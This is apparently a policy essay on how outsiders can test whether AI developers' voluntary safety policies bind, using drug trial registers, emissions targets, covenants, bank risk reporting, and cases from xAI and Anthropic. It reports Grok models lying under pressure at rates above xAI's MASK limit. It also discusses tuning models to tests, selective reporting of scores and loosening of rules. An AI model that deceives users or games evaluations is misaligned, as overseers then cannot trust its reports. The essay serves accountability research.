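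Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn's screening rule would have excluded this announcement from their sample. The rise counts against the view that investors always punish a company for slowing down, since any fear of the delay was too weak to outweigh the day's other news. But it can't show whether investors saw the delay as a real sacrifice, so evidence of what Anthropic gave up has to come from its conduct.

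### One share and a hundred

Studies such as Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn's can detect a 1% reaction because unrelated news averages out across many companies. Suppose an ordinary share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%. Over three days the standard deviation is 2% × √3, or 3.5%, and the average reaction across 100 independent companies has a standard error of 0.35%. If the daily standard deviation of Anthropic's shares remained at 7.8%, the standard error for a single three-day reaction would be 13.5%, almost forty times as large.

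Repeating the measurement would improve its precision only slowly. An 80% chance of detecting a 1% reaction requires a standard error of about 0.36%, which would take around 1,400 separate announcements at Anthropic's November volatility. Newly listed shares usually become less volatile, but even at 3% a day researchers would need about 210 announcements. A company that makes five important safety announcements a year would take more than four decades to reach that number.

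Researchers could pool announcements from several AI companies instead, but few of these companies have a share price that mainly reflects AI. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but its value also depends on rockets and satellites. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose investors also care about advertising and cloud computing. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are listed, but each has large businesses outside frontier AI.

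Suppose a safety policy delays a model at a cost of $2 billion. If the developer were a separate company worth $100 billion, its shares should fall by 2%. If it belongs to a parent worth $3 trillion, the parent's shares should fall by only 0.07%, which is hard to distinguish from a typical daily movement of 1.5%. Researchers would need about 4,000 such announcements to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The same $2 billion would be only 0.14% of Anthropic's current value.

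Larger shocks are easier to detect. If a serious breach led a government to ban a company's main model, investors might cut its value by a fifth within hours, and a single event could be informative. Routine decisions about testing and release dates will seldom move a share price that much. A developer whose shares don't trade has no daily price, and its valuation usually changes only when it raises money, by which time investors are also weighing months of other news.

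## Drug-industry registers and complaint files

Public registers let outsiders check a company's promises one at a time, even if the company isn't publicly traded. The drug industry has several. Industry bodies in Britain and Sweden publish their rulings on drug marketing, the US government website ClinicalTrials.gov lists clinical trials and their results, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of studies that companies still owe on drugs it has approved.

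### Complaints about drug marketing

Britain's drug-industry association has had a marketing code since 1958 and Sweden's since 1969. Both codes ban misleading claims and restrict gifts to doctors. Each association appoints a body to rule on complaints from rival companies, doctors, regulators or the public. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) analyses the complaints and rulings from 2004 to 2012.

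| | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach of the code | 597 | 536 |
| Breaches classed as serious | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Complaints from health professionals | 40% | 7% |
| Complaints from the body's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |
| Average yearly charges, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.005% | 0.014% |

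Each body found more than one breach a week, most often misleading information. In one British advertisement, Takeda claimed there were "no long-term cardio-vascular concerns" about its diabetes drug Actos, without mentioning that the drug could cause heart failure.

Across the two countries, 46 companies committed at least one serious breach and seven committed more than ten each, led by Pfizer with 19 and Bayer with 16. Large companies run more campaigns, so these totals don't show that they were more careless than small ones. Breaches that follow an earlier ruling are more informative, because the company can't plead ignorance. In 33 British cases, a company broke an undertaking it had given after a previous ruling. In Sweden, Bayer kept claiming that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly, despite three successive rulings against it.

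The charges were too small to deter much. A Swedish company paid about €15,800 for a serious offence, which is little compared with the millions a campaign might earn. For every €100 of drug sales, companies paid about 1.4 cents in charges in Sweden and half a cent in Britain. American drug companies, by comparison, spent about €9 of every €100 on promotion, according to an estimate cited by Zetterqvist and colleagues. The charges are meant to fund the complaints system, not to cancel out the profit from a breach. Bad publicity may harm a company more, at least in Britain, where the complaints body advertises serious breaches in the professional press.

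### Poor conduct or good detection

Britain and Sweden recorded similar numbers of breaches, although Britain has more than six times as many people. That doesn't mean their drug companies behaved equally well or badly, because the number of recorded breaches depends on two things:

recorded breaches = actual breaches × share detected

A country with 200 breaches that detects 30% of them records 60. So does a country with 600 breaches that detects 10%.

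The two countries detected breaches differently. Swedish companies had to send their printed and online advertisements to an examiner, whose monitoring led to 430 cases. The British body was also supposed to monitor advertising, but started only two cases that way in nine years. But it kept complainants' names confidential and received 45 complaints from current or former industry employees, while the Swedish bodies received none.

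These differences probably affected which offences came to light. Seventeen of Britain's 100 serious cases involved breaches of the rules on meetings and hospitality. In one, Bayer invited health professionals to a 75-minute meeting followed by a champagne reception and a gourmet dinner. None of Sweden's serious cases involved hospitality. Swedish companies may have broken the hospitality rules less often, but an examiner who reads advertisements is also unlikely to discover such breaches.

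Trends are just as hard to interpret. Between 2004 and 2012, the number of Swedish cases in breach fell by 23%, but the number of advertisements that companies submitted fell by 41%, so breaches per submitted advertisement rose by about 31% (0.77 ÷ 0.59 = 1.31). This figure is rough because journal advertisements fell much faster than other kinds and some cases did not come from submitted material. Checking a random sample of advertisements every year in both countries would give a better measure, because it would keep the detection rate roughly constant.

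Even an accurate count would not show how far the codes themselves bind companies, because the codes overlap with the law. European law already bans advertising prescription drugs to the public, for example, and regulators in both countries have delegated part of their legal duties to the industry bodies. A company that follows its code may therefore be doing so because the law requires it.

### What companies promise about trials

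A clinical trial register is a more systematic check than a complaint file because it can list every trial, not only those someone complains about. It also records a trial before anyone knows the result, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide.

Drug companies set up their own trial registers before medical journals required registration. Glaxo Wellcome, now GlaxoSmithKline, started one in 1999, but according to *Registering transparency* the register contained no results. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. Three years later they reported that registration, once unusual, had become normal practice.

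Goldacre, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmaceutical companies’ policies on access to trial data, results, and methods*, read 527 pages of policy from 42 companies. Among 23 of the largest, 21 promised to register all their trials and 22 promised to share summary results. Only two said they audited their own compliance.

Many of the drug companies' promises to publish trial results would be hard to break. Merck Serono said that all its trials in patients "will be considered" for publication, and Purdue promised to publish the results of "many" of its trials. Companies often gave no deadline for posting results, so they could leave a result unpublished forever without breaching their policies.

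Written policies can also understate what companies do. Of the 23 companies that replied to the researchers, 11 said they did more than they had publicly promised. Novo Nordisk said it considered every request for trial data, including those outside its stated policy, but did not publicize this because it didn't want to encourage them.

### What the trial register shows

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to post the results of certain trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. The deadline is one year after the "primary completion date", when researchers last examine a participant to measure the trial's main outcome. Anyone can calculate the deadline from the register.

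*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, checked the whole register in September 2019 for trials with results due. It started with 316,342 trials and excluded those that the law did not cover, those not yet due and 666 with official permission to report late. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of the remaining 4,209 trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and government. But companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave an overdue trial unreported.

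More recent estimates of the share of missing results are lower, but they vary. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very likely covers. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, cites 21.5% from an independent tracking tool in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). The figures differ partly because the register does not show which trials the law covers. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains how the institute's tool infers this from other entries. The tool also allows sponsors an extra 30 days before counting a trial as overdue.

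Neither figure shows that sponsors have become more punctual since 2019, when 36.2% of results were missing. The first deadlines under the current rules fell in January 2018, so sponsors that missed them had less than two years to catch up by 2019, compared with eight by 2026. CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says* describes a later study in which 43.2% of 3,951 industry trials fully complied with the reporting rules.

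The FDA can fine sponsors $11,569 a day for each trial with missing results, according to the tracker, or about $4.2 million a year. By 2026 it had sent eight warning letters and imposed no fines, TranspariMED reports. Sponsors that received a formal notice took a median of three weeks to post their results, according to CenterWatch, so complying can't have been very difficult for most of them. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients and check how many then post their missing results.

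### Promises and results compared

Almost all the large companies promised to share results, but the share of trials for which companies met the legal requirements, 43.2%, understates how often the large ones kept their promises. Many had promised no deadline, so they could report late and break the law without breaking their own policy. The 43.2% also includes smaller companies, and DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors with many registered trials were much more likely to report on time. A fair test would compare each company's policy with the trials it covers, using the policy's own start date and exceptions.

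Good reporting is also weak evidence that a company's policy binds if the law requires that reporting, so trials the law doesn't cover are a better test of voluntary promises. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials of one class of diabetes drugs and found that sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 completed trials that the law covered (89%), but for only 177 of the other 687 (26%). The law probably explains much of the gap, although the two groups of trials differ in other ways and many of the sponsors were not companies.

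A company gains from publishing a success, so its promise to publish trials "regardless of outcome" binds only when the drug does badly. Trials with disappointing results are therefore the most revealing. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Among 101 trials not subject to the 2007 law, all 72 with positive results were published without misleading interpretation. Of the other 29, ten were never published and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. Companies had thus published 83% of all the trials without misleading interpretation, but only 41% of those without positive results.

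Companies faithfully published five of the six trials that were subject to the law and lacked positive results. With so few trials, an apparent improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The Good Pharma Scorecard, a ranking by the non-profit Bioethics International, covers only drugs that the FDA has approved, so a company could get a perfect score while hiding every trial of a drug that failed. Stanford Medicine's *Mello on ranking clinical trial reporting of drug companies* (2017) reports that the 2017 edition assessed 553 trials of 19 drugs from 11 large companies, and that Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi both scored 100%.

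Rankings may still change what companies do. In *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices*, Miller, Ross and colleagues (2019) found that 25% of large companies met the study's standard for sharing data on individual participants. After the researchers applied their ranking tool, 33% did, an increase of one company in a group of about a dozen.

### Studies owed after approval

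The FDA often approves a drug while some questions about it remain open. It can require the company to complete a study by a set deadline, for instance to confirm that a drug approved on early evidence helps patients. Companies can also agree to studies that no law requires. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* gives the official terms, "postmarketing requirements" for compulsory studies and "postmarketing commitments" for voluntary ones. The commitments are closer to a self-imposed policy, though a company waiting for approval may not feel free to refuse them.

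Companies often finish these studies late. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* tracked clinical studies that regulators had attached to cancer drug approvals. By December 2018, companies had met all their obligations on time for five of 17 uses approved in the United States and late for eight. The other four still had unfinished studies, and two of those were behind schedule. The record was worse in Europe, where companies had met all their obligations for only half of the approved uses, just one of them on time. Everything still open there was behind schedule.

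The evidence on voluntary studies comes from *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, which covers drugs approved between 2009 and 2012. Just over half of these drugs came with at least one voluntary commitment. Companies nearly always registered the new clinical trials they had agreed to and posted the results, but they posted the vast majority of those results after the FDA's submission deadline.

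The two studies recorded different events, so they don't show that companies take voluntary promises less seriously than their obligations to the regulator. The cancer study recorded when companies met those obligations, while the study of voluntary commitments recorded when results appeared on the public register. A company could send the FDA its report on time and post the results months later.

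Voluntary and compulsory commitments also involve different kinds of work. Only 15% of the voluntary commitments were clinical studies, and most of the rest concerned product quality. Suppose companies finish 50% of clinical studies and 90% of laboratory tasks on time, whether or not the work is compulsory. If 80% of the compulsory work and 15% of the voluntary work is clinical, they will finish 58% of compulsory work and 84% of voluntary work on time. Companies would then seem better at keeping voluntary promises, even though they treat both kinds the same way.

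Researchers also cannot directly compare today's postmarketing commitments with those from before the 2007 law. The term then also covered compulsory studies, and 74% of commitments were clinical.

The FDA may also release a company from its obligation to do a study if the study is no longer feasible or would no longer produce useful data. The cancer study found a median delay of zero months for the American obligations, but it counted five releases as obligations met on time. A register should therefore list releases separately and give the reason for each.

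### A register for frontier models

Outsiders can check drug trials because each trial has a number, a start date and a due date set by a fixed rule. Frontier AI developers already publish some comparable information in model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and test results, and system cards, which also cover the safeguards around it. But a developer usually writes these documents for a release and decides what to include, whereas a register would have an entry for the model from the start of training.

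| Entry in the register | What it would let outsiders check | Do model and system cards supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent number for each training run and model version | Whether the company tested the version it released | Partly; they name the model but often not the exact version |
| Start and end of training, and computing power used | Whether the run was large enough to trigger the framework | Rarely |
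| Planned tests, with the result that would require action | Whether the company dropped a test or moved the threshold | Rarely before the tests |
| Date and result of each test | Whether testing ended before release | Results usually; dates less often |
| First internal use and public release | Whether safeguards were in place on time | Public release usually; internal use rarely |
| Safeguards and the reasons for release | Whether the company met its own conditions | Often, in varying detail |
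| Models delayed, abandoned or never released | Whether the company stopped when its policy required it to | Rarely |

The last row matters for the same reason that trials of failed drugs do. If a company abandons a model because it is too dangerous, its policy may have worked, but a collection of release documents would not record that decision.

A register would also need to define what counts as a new model. A trial ends with a last visit, but a developer can keep training a model for months after release. The register could require a new entry whenever the company changes the version it offers customers or uses more than a set amount of computing power on further training. The deadline for test results could then run from the first day of use, including use by the company's own staff.

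Developers might object that advance registration would reveal their plans to competitors. ClinicalTrials.gov deals with a similar problem by letting some sponsors delay posting their results. An AI register could keep sensitive entries sealed for a fixed period while publishing how many there are and when they will open. Details that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon might have to stay sealed longer.

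Voluntary registration would leave gaps, as the drug industry's early registers did. Journal editors helped close those gaps by refusing to publish unregistered trials, and large customers or cloud providers could similarly refuse unregistered models. Someone would still have to verify the entries, for example by comparing them with internal records like those that inspectors examine at drug manufacturers.

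If each entry included a planned release date, researchers could also begin to estimate what a company would have done without its policy. If the developer in the release-date example had registered day 100 before testing began and then waited until day 130 for the tests to finish, the entry would be evidence of a thirty-day delay. A company could exaggerate the delay by registering an unrealistically early date. To detect this, researchers could check how often it misses its planned dates for models far below its capability thresholds, where the policy gives it no reason to wait.

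## Dated targets and numerical limits

Outsiders can check a company's promise without a register if the company has published a number and a date. Many companies published both when they set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020.

### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms that had reported an emissions target for 2020 to CDP. Each target covered at least 80% of the firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought, and ran for more than three years. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

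| Outcome | Firms | Share of firms | Firms whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

Firms in the last row kept answering CDP's survey but stopped reporting on the target without having met it. Leaving them out makes the record look much better, because 88% of the firms that reported an outcome had met their targets. Some of the firms that stopped reporting had promised a fixed cut in total emissions, so the researchers could work out the result from the emissions those firms disclosed, and found that 63.2% would have missed. If the same share of all 320 firms in that row missed, the number of failures would rise from 88 to about 290, or 28% of the sample.

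Some of the firms that stopped reporting on their 2020 targets had replaced them with more ambitious ones for later years, so not all of them were hiding a failure. As a group, they cut emissions about as fast as the firms that met their targets, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of these cases, since only 15% of the firms stopped reporting in 2020.

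Jiang and colleagues found that firms benefited from announcing targets but faced no measurable penalty for missing them. Announcements improved firms' media sentiment and environmental ratings, though not their share prices. Compared with firms that met their targets, the 88 that failed saw no significant change in their share prices, environmental ratings, media sentiment or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders.

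Firms that admitted failure may even have fared worse than those that kept quiet. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 acknowledged the miss. All three firms that the press covered, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, were among the 26. After articles with the failure in the headline, FedEx's shares fell 4.2% more than expected over 12 trading days, and Kraft Heinz's fell 5.8% more than expected. A share that typically moves 2% a day has a standard deviation of about 7% over 12 days, so both falls could easily be chance.

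Some of the 633 firms that succeeded may have had targets that were easy to meet. The firms also reported their own outcomes, although the researchers confirmed that those classed as failures had cut their emissions less.

### Results that pile up at a limit

An emissions target gives one result per company. A numerical limit that applies to every new product or every quarter gives many, so researchers can study their distribution. If the limit makes no difference, the results should run smoothly across it, without bunching, which is an unusually large number of results just on the permitted side.

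For example, imagine that many AI developers promise not to release a model that gives harmful answers to 50% or more of the questions on some test. Researchers collect a few hundred published scores and sort them into bands two percentage points wide. They fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from 50%, then use it to predict how many scores would fall near the limit if the limit had no effect. The curve predicts 5 scores between 48% and 50%, but the researchers count 11. If scores are independent, the chance of finding at least 11 is:

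P(X ≥ 11) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ ÷ k!, summed from k = 0 to 10

This is about 1.4%. The researchers should also check the band just above the limit, which should contain fewer scores than expected if companies have moved some below the limit. If the curve predicts 5 scores in that band too and they find only 1, the chance of finding one or fewer is about 4%.

They need to choose the band before looking at the data, because someone who tries ten separate bands has about a 13% chance of finding at least one excess that large by chance. The prediction of 5 is also an estimate, and a different curve might have given 7.

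Real bunching can have at least three causes. Developers may have worked on unsafe models until they met the limit, in which case the policy changed what they did. They may have published only the favourable results. Or they may have tuned the model to the test, so that it does better on those questions but not on others.

A developer can report results selectively without lying outright. If a model's true score is 51% and repeat runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a single run has about a 25% chance of scoring below 50%. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score, the chance that the published score is below 50% rises to 77%.

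An independent measurement can distinguish between these explanations. For example, researchers remeasured pollution at plants that auditors had reported as just under the limit. The table gives invented scores for a model whose developer reported a score of 49%.

| What the developer did | Outside test, same questions | Outside test, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Made the model safer | 49% | 49% |
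| Published the best of five runs | 51% | 51% |
| Tuned the model to the test | 49% | 62% |

The gap between 49% and 51% is too small to detect reliably in one model, so outsiders would need to retest all 11 models just inside the limit and average the differences. A limit can bind even if results don't bunch just inside it, because a cautious developer might aim for 40% to be sure of passing.

### Limits in loan contracts

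Finance has numerical limits with clear consequences. Many business loans include covenants, conditions the borrower must meet, such as keeping its debt below four times its yearly earnings. A borrower that breaches one is in technical default even if it has never missed a payment, and its lenders can then demand their money back. *Creditor control rights and resource allocation within firms* (2026) explains that this puts lenders in a strong position to influence the company's decisions.

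*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) found that companies' capital investment falls sharply after they breach a loan covenant. Lenders use the threat of calling in the loan to intervene in how the company is run. The falls were concentrated in companies where lenders had more reason to worry about managers' incentives or about managers knowing things that lenders didn't.

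A simple comparison would not have shown this, because companies that breach covenants are usually in trouble and might have cut investment anyway. Chava and Roberts used a method called regression discontinuity, which relies on the limit being sharp. A company with debt of 4.1 times earnings is in nearly the same condition as one at 3.9, but only the first has breached. In its basic form, the method fits this equation:

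investmentᵢ = a + δ × breachᵢ + f(distanceᵢ) + eᵢ

Here f(distanceᵢ) is the gradual change in investment as a company gets closer to the limit or further past it, breachᵢ equals 1 for companies over the limit, and δ is the jump at the limit. Suppose companies at 3.9 invest 6.0% of their capital and companies at 4.1 invest 4.9%. If the general trend accounts for 0.1 points of that fall, the breach accounts for the other 1.0 point.

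The method fails if companies can choose which side of the limit they fall on, so bunching just inside the limit is a warning sign. Borrowers try to avoid breaching their covenants, and an unusually large number sit just inside them. Some may have got there by skilful accounting, which could make them different from the companies just outside.

Regression discontinuity also misses any effect a limit has before a company reaches it. A study of earnings calls, described in a Northern Finance Association abstract, found that managers who worried about future covenant breaches also cut investment and borrowing, and that these cuts were large compared with the effects of actual breaches. If borrowers on both sides of the limit have already cut back, the jump between them understates the covenant's total effect.

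Unlike a self-imposed policy, a covenant lets somebody else act on a breach. The lender's right to repayment works like the deposit in Schelling's argument. Researchers could still use the method for AI by comparing models that had just crossed a capability threshold with models that had just missed it. If developers took, say, 40 days longer to release the first group, crossing the threshold evidently mattered. The comparison would need dozens of models near the threshold and test scores that developers couldn't manipulate.

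### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks have had some room to steer. Regulators require a bank to hold capital against losses on its trading, and have let large banks calculate the risk themselves. The usual measure is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only about one trading day in a hundred. Slides by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, give the basic rule:

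capital charge = k × value-at-risk

The multiplier k depends on how often the bank's losses exceeded its reported figure over the past year. If k is 3 and the honest figure is $15 million, the bank needs $45 million of capital. Reporting $10 million reduces that to $30 million, but losses will then exceed the reported figure too often. If the bank's daily results follow a normal curve, this will happen on about 6% of days, or roughly four times a quarter, compared with less than once a quarter for a bank that reports honestly.

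A bank's own risk figure is easier to check than most company claims because it can be compared with later losses, which the bank can't simply choose. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its risk figure substantially more often in the following quarter. Their first draft, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2014), reported three times as many such cases for a fall in capital of one standard deviation.

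Bad models alone would not easily explain this pattern. A bank with a poor model should underestimate its risk whether or not it is short of capital, but these banks did so more when a low figure benefited them more. Begley and colleagues also supported the view that the incentive was the cause by using a point in the capital rules where the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. Underreporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under stress. According to the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), banks' figures were therefore least informative when accurate ones mattered most.

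An AI developer that tests its own models has a similar opportunity. Researchers could look for the same pattern by checking whether developers' safety scores differ more from outside scores when a rival has just launched a better model. They would need an outside score for every model, because serious AI incidents are too rare to check developers' scores against, as daily trading losses are used to check banks' risk estimates.

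### xAI's limit on lying

Few AI companies give outsiders a number to check, though xAI did for almost a year. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and said it planned to release an updated version within three months (xAI, 2025). The next version is dated 20 August, about three months late (xAI, 2025). It made deployment conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

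MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie and record its answer. They then ask about the same thing in a separate, neutral setting to find out what it believes. They count a lie if the model holds a consistent belief and its first answer contradicted that belief. xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies.

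Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI said in its announcement that it had quietly released the model the week before under the code name "sonic", so customers were using it at about the time the limit appeared.

The card does not mention the limit. It says the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because xAI built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also suggests that the result came from training the model to answer every request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited, which may have included requests to mislead.

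The coding model broke the rule as written, because the framework contained no exemption for coding models. In its next framework, from December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the limit without adding one. The defence has some merit, since MASK consists of conversational questions and a model that lies in a press release may still report honestly on its code. But according to the same card, customers can use the model for general chat. Gallagher also argues, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models do.

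Later cards gave more results.

| Model | Date of card | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Not reported |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% | 46% |

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contains a second result over the limit, for a general model in its quicker mode, where the coding defence isn't available. The card also shows how easily the score moves. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. The August framework had said that xAI directly instructs its models not to deceive users. Yet the card says in one place that xAI had adopted such an instruction for Grok 4 Fast and in another that the prompt it deployed contained no explicit one.

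xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 49%, though Gallagher calls it an honesty rate. The figure attracted attention because it was so close to the limit. xAI tested the model with the prompt customers would get, which makes the result more useful than one from a special setup.

Two results, 71.9% and 49%, are too few to show that scores bunch just below the 50% limit. Nobody knows how many Grok models would have scored just under 50% if xAI had set no limit, so there is no baseline for comparison. If each model had a 10% chance of scoring between 45% and 50%, at least one of two would do so 19% of the time. Counting all five figures in the table adds little, because they come from three related models, two of which appear twice.

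It is also unclear which way Grok 4.1's score had moved. The older Grok 4 scored 43%, so the new model was closer to the limit. xAI says honesty training reduced Grok 4.1's rate of lying, but doesn't give the rate before that training. The limit was binding if an early version scored 58% and xAI delayed the launch to bring the score down, but slack if the first version scored 49%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the test can't distinguish 49% from 50%.

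Outsiders could gather some of the evidence. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* describes a public set of more than 1,000 examples and reports tests of 30 widely used models, so researchers could rerun xAI's test and start to estimate the normal spread of scores. They would also need new questions, because a developer can train its models on public ones. Only xAI could supply the rest, including scores from earlier versions, the number of times it ran the test and the results for any models it held back.

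The framework's other numerical limit was also less precise than it looked. xAI promised that its models would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In tests for Grok 4.1, the filter that screens users' requests missed 3% of the restricted biology questions, but 20% when the request included text designed to trick the system. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies to such attacks. The model might also have refused some of the questions that got past the filter, so neither figure directly measures the answer rate xAI promised to limit.

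Even a well-defined MASK limit might have done little for safety. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks from models that pursue their own goals.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% in April 2026, on a modified version of the test. A company can also change a limit instead of meeting it, and the framework that xAI (2026) brought into effect on 30 June has no MASK limit and no other number in its place. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then gave a rate of 0.67%, using new grading that doesn't count answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gave 1.90% on the same basis. These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones, and by then xAI was treating the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

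## Rules rewritten when they begin to cost something

xAI can no longer break its limit on dishonest models, because it dropped the limit in June 2026. Any company that can amend its own policy has the same way out. An auditor who compares its conduct with the current text will find nothing wrong, so researchers also have to study how the text changes.

### Amendments as data

The first step is to collect every dated version of a policy. Some companies publish old versions with the changes marked, and web archives can fill some of the gaps. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article, tracks changes to the safety policies of the major AI companies.

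Researchers then split each new version of the policy into separate changes and code each as tighter, looser or neutral. A change is looser if it allows something the old version forbade. The coders should not know the company's launch dates, because they may be quicker to code a change as looser if they know it came a week before a big launch. They should also record rules that disappear without an announcement, as many companies' emissions targets for 2020 did.

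The last step is to compare the timing of the changes with events that made the old rule expensive. Suppose a developer launches four models a year, so the 30-day windows before its launches cover 120 days, or 33% of the year. It has loosened its policy five times, and four of those changes fell inside a window. If the timing were random, the chance of at least four would be:

5 × 0.33⁴ × 0.67 + 0.33⁵ ≈ 4%

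If four out of five changes that loosen a company's policy came just before launches, the company may be escaping its own rules, or its policy reviews and launches may share a calendar. A company that tests its models before each launch will notice problems with its policy at about the same time, and some of the resulting changes will be sensible. The timing of changes that tighten the policy helps to distinguish the two explanations. If four out of five of those also came just before launches, the shared calendar is probably the explanation. If only one did, the difference suggests that the company was escaping its rules, though a gap that large would still arise by chance about 10% of the time.

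The test also weakens as launches become more frequent. With eight launches a year, the windows could cover 66% of days, and at least four of five changes would fall inside them by chance 44% of the time. Changes made in the same new version aren't independent, so they should count as one event.

A launch date only roughly indicates when a rule becomes burdensome. A better date, where researchers can find it, is the first day the old rule would have required the company to do something it had not yet done.

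### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase is an unusually well-documented example because investigators obtained the bank's emails and risk reports. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Other traders nicknamed the man who placed the bets the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the events.

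In mid-January 2012 the office's value-at-risk exceeded its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million. The bank's chief executive and chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bankwide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model for the office, which cut its measured value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million and brought it back within its limit without the office having sold anything.

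The office then took on much more risk. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. Between January and April, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. Managers mostly let the breaches continue or raised the limits.

In May the bank replaced the new model with the old one. Its internal inquiry found, among other faults, that a spreadsheet divided the change in a price by the sum of the old and new prices when the modeller had meant to use their average. If a price rises from 100 to 110, dividing by the average gives 9.5% and dividing by the sum gives 4.8%, so the mistake made prices look about half as volatile as they were. In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay American and British regulators about $920 million.

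The bank changed how it measured risk but kept the limit at $95 million, so a researcher who collected only versions of the limit would have missed the change. AI companies could do the same by changing a test or redefining a capability threshold, and researchers should count such changes as amendments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has published the most complete record of amendments to its risk policy of any AI company. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy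 dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed for loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent protection.

The table codes the main changes, using the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some of the coding is debatable.

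| Version | Date | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between full tests instead of three; a threshold for autonomous models now triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No longer promises to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
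| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | None |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause whatever rivals do | Regular risk reports, published safety goals and some outside review |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rules out a broader reading of the AI research threshold | None |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None | Anthropic's trustees can demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
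| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Unclear; revises a weapons threshold | Unclear |
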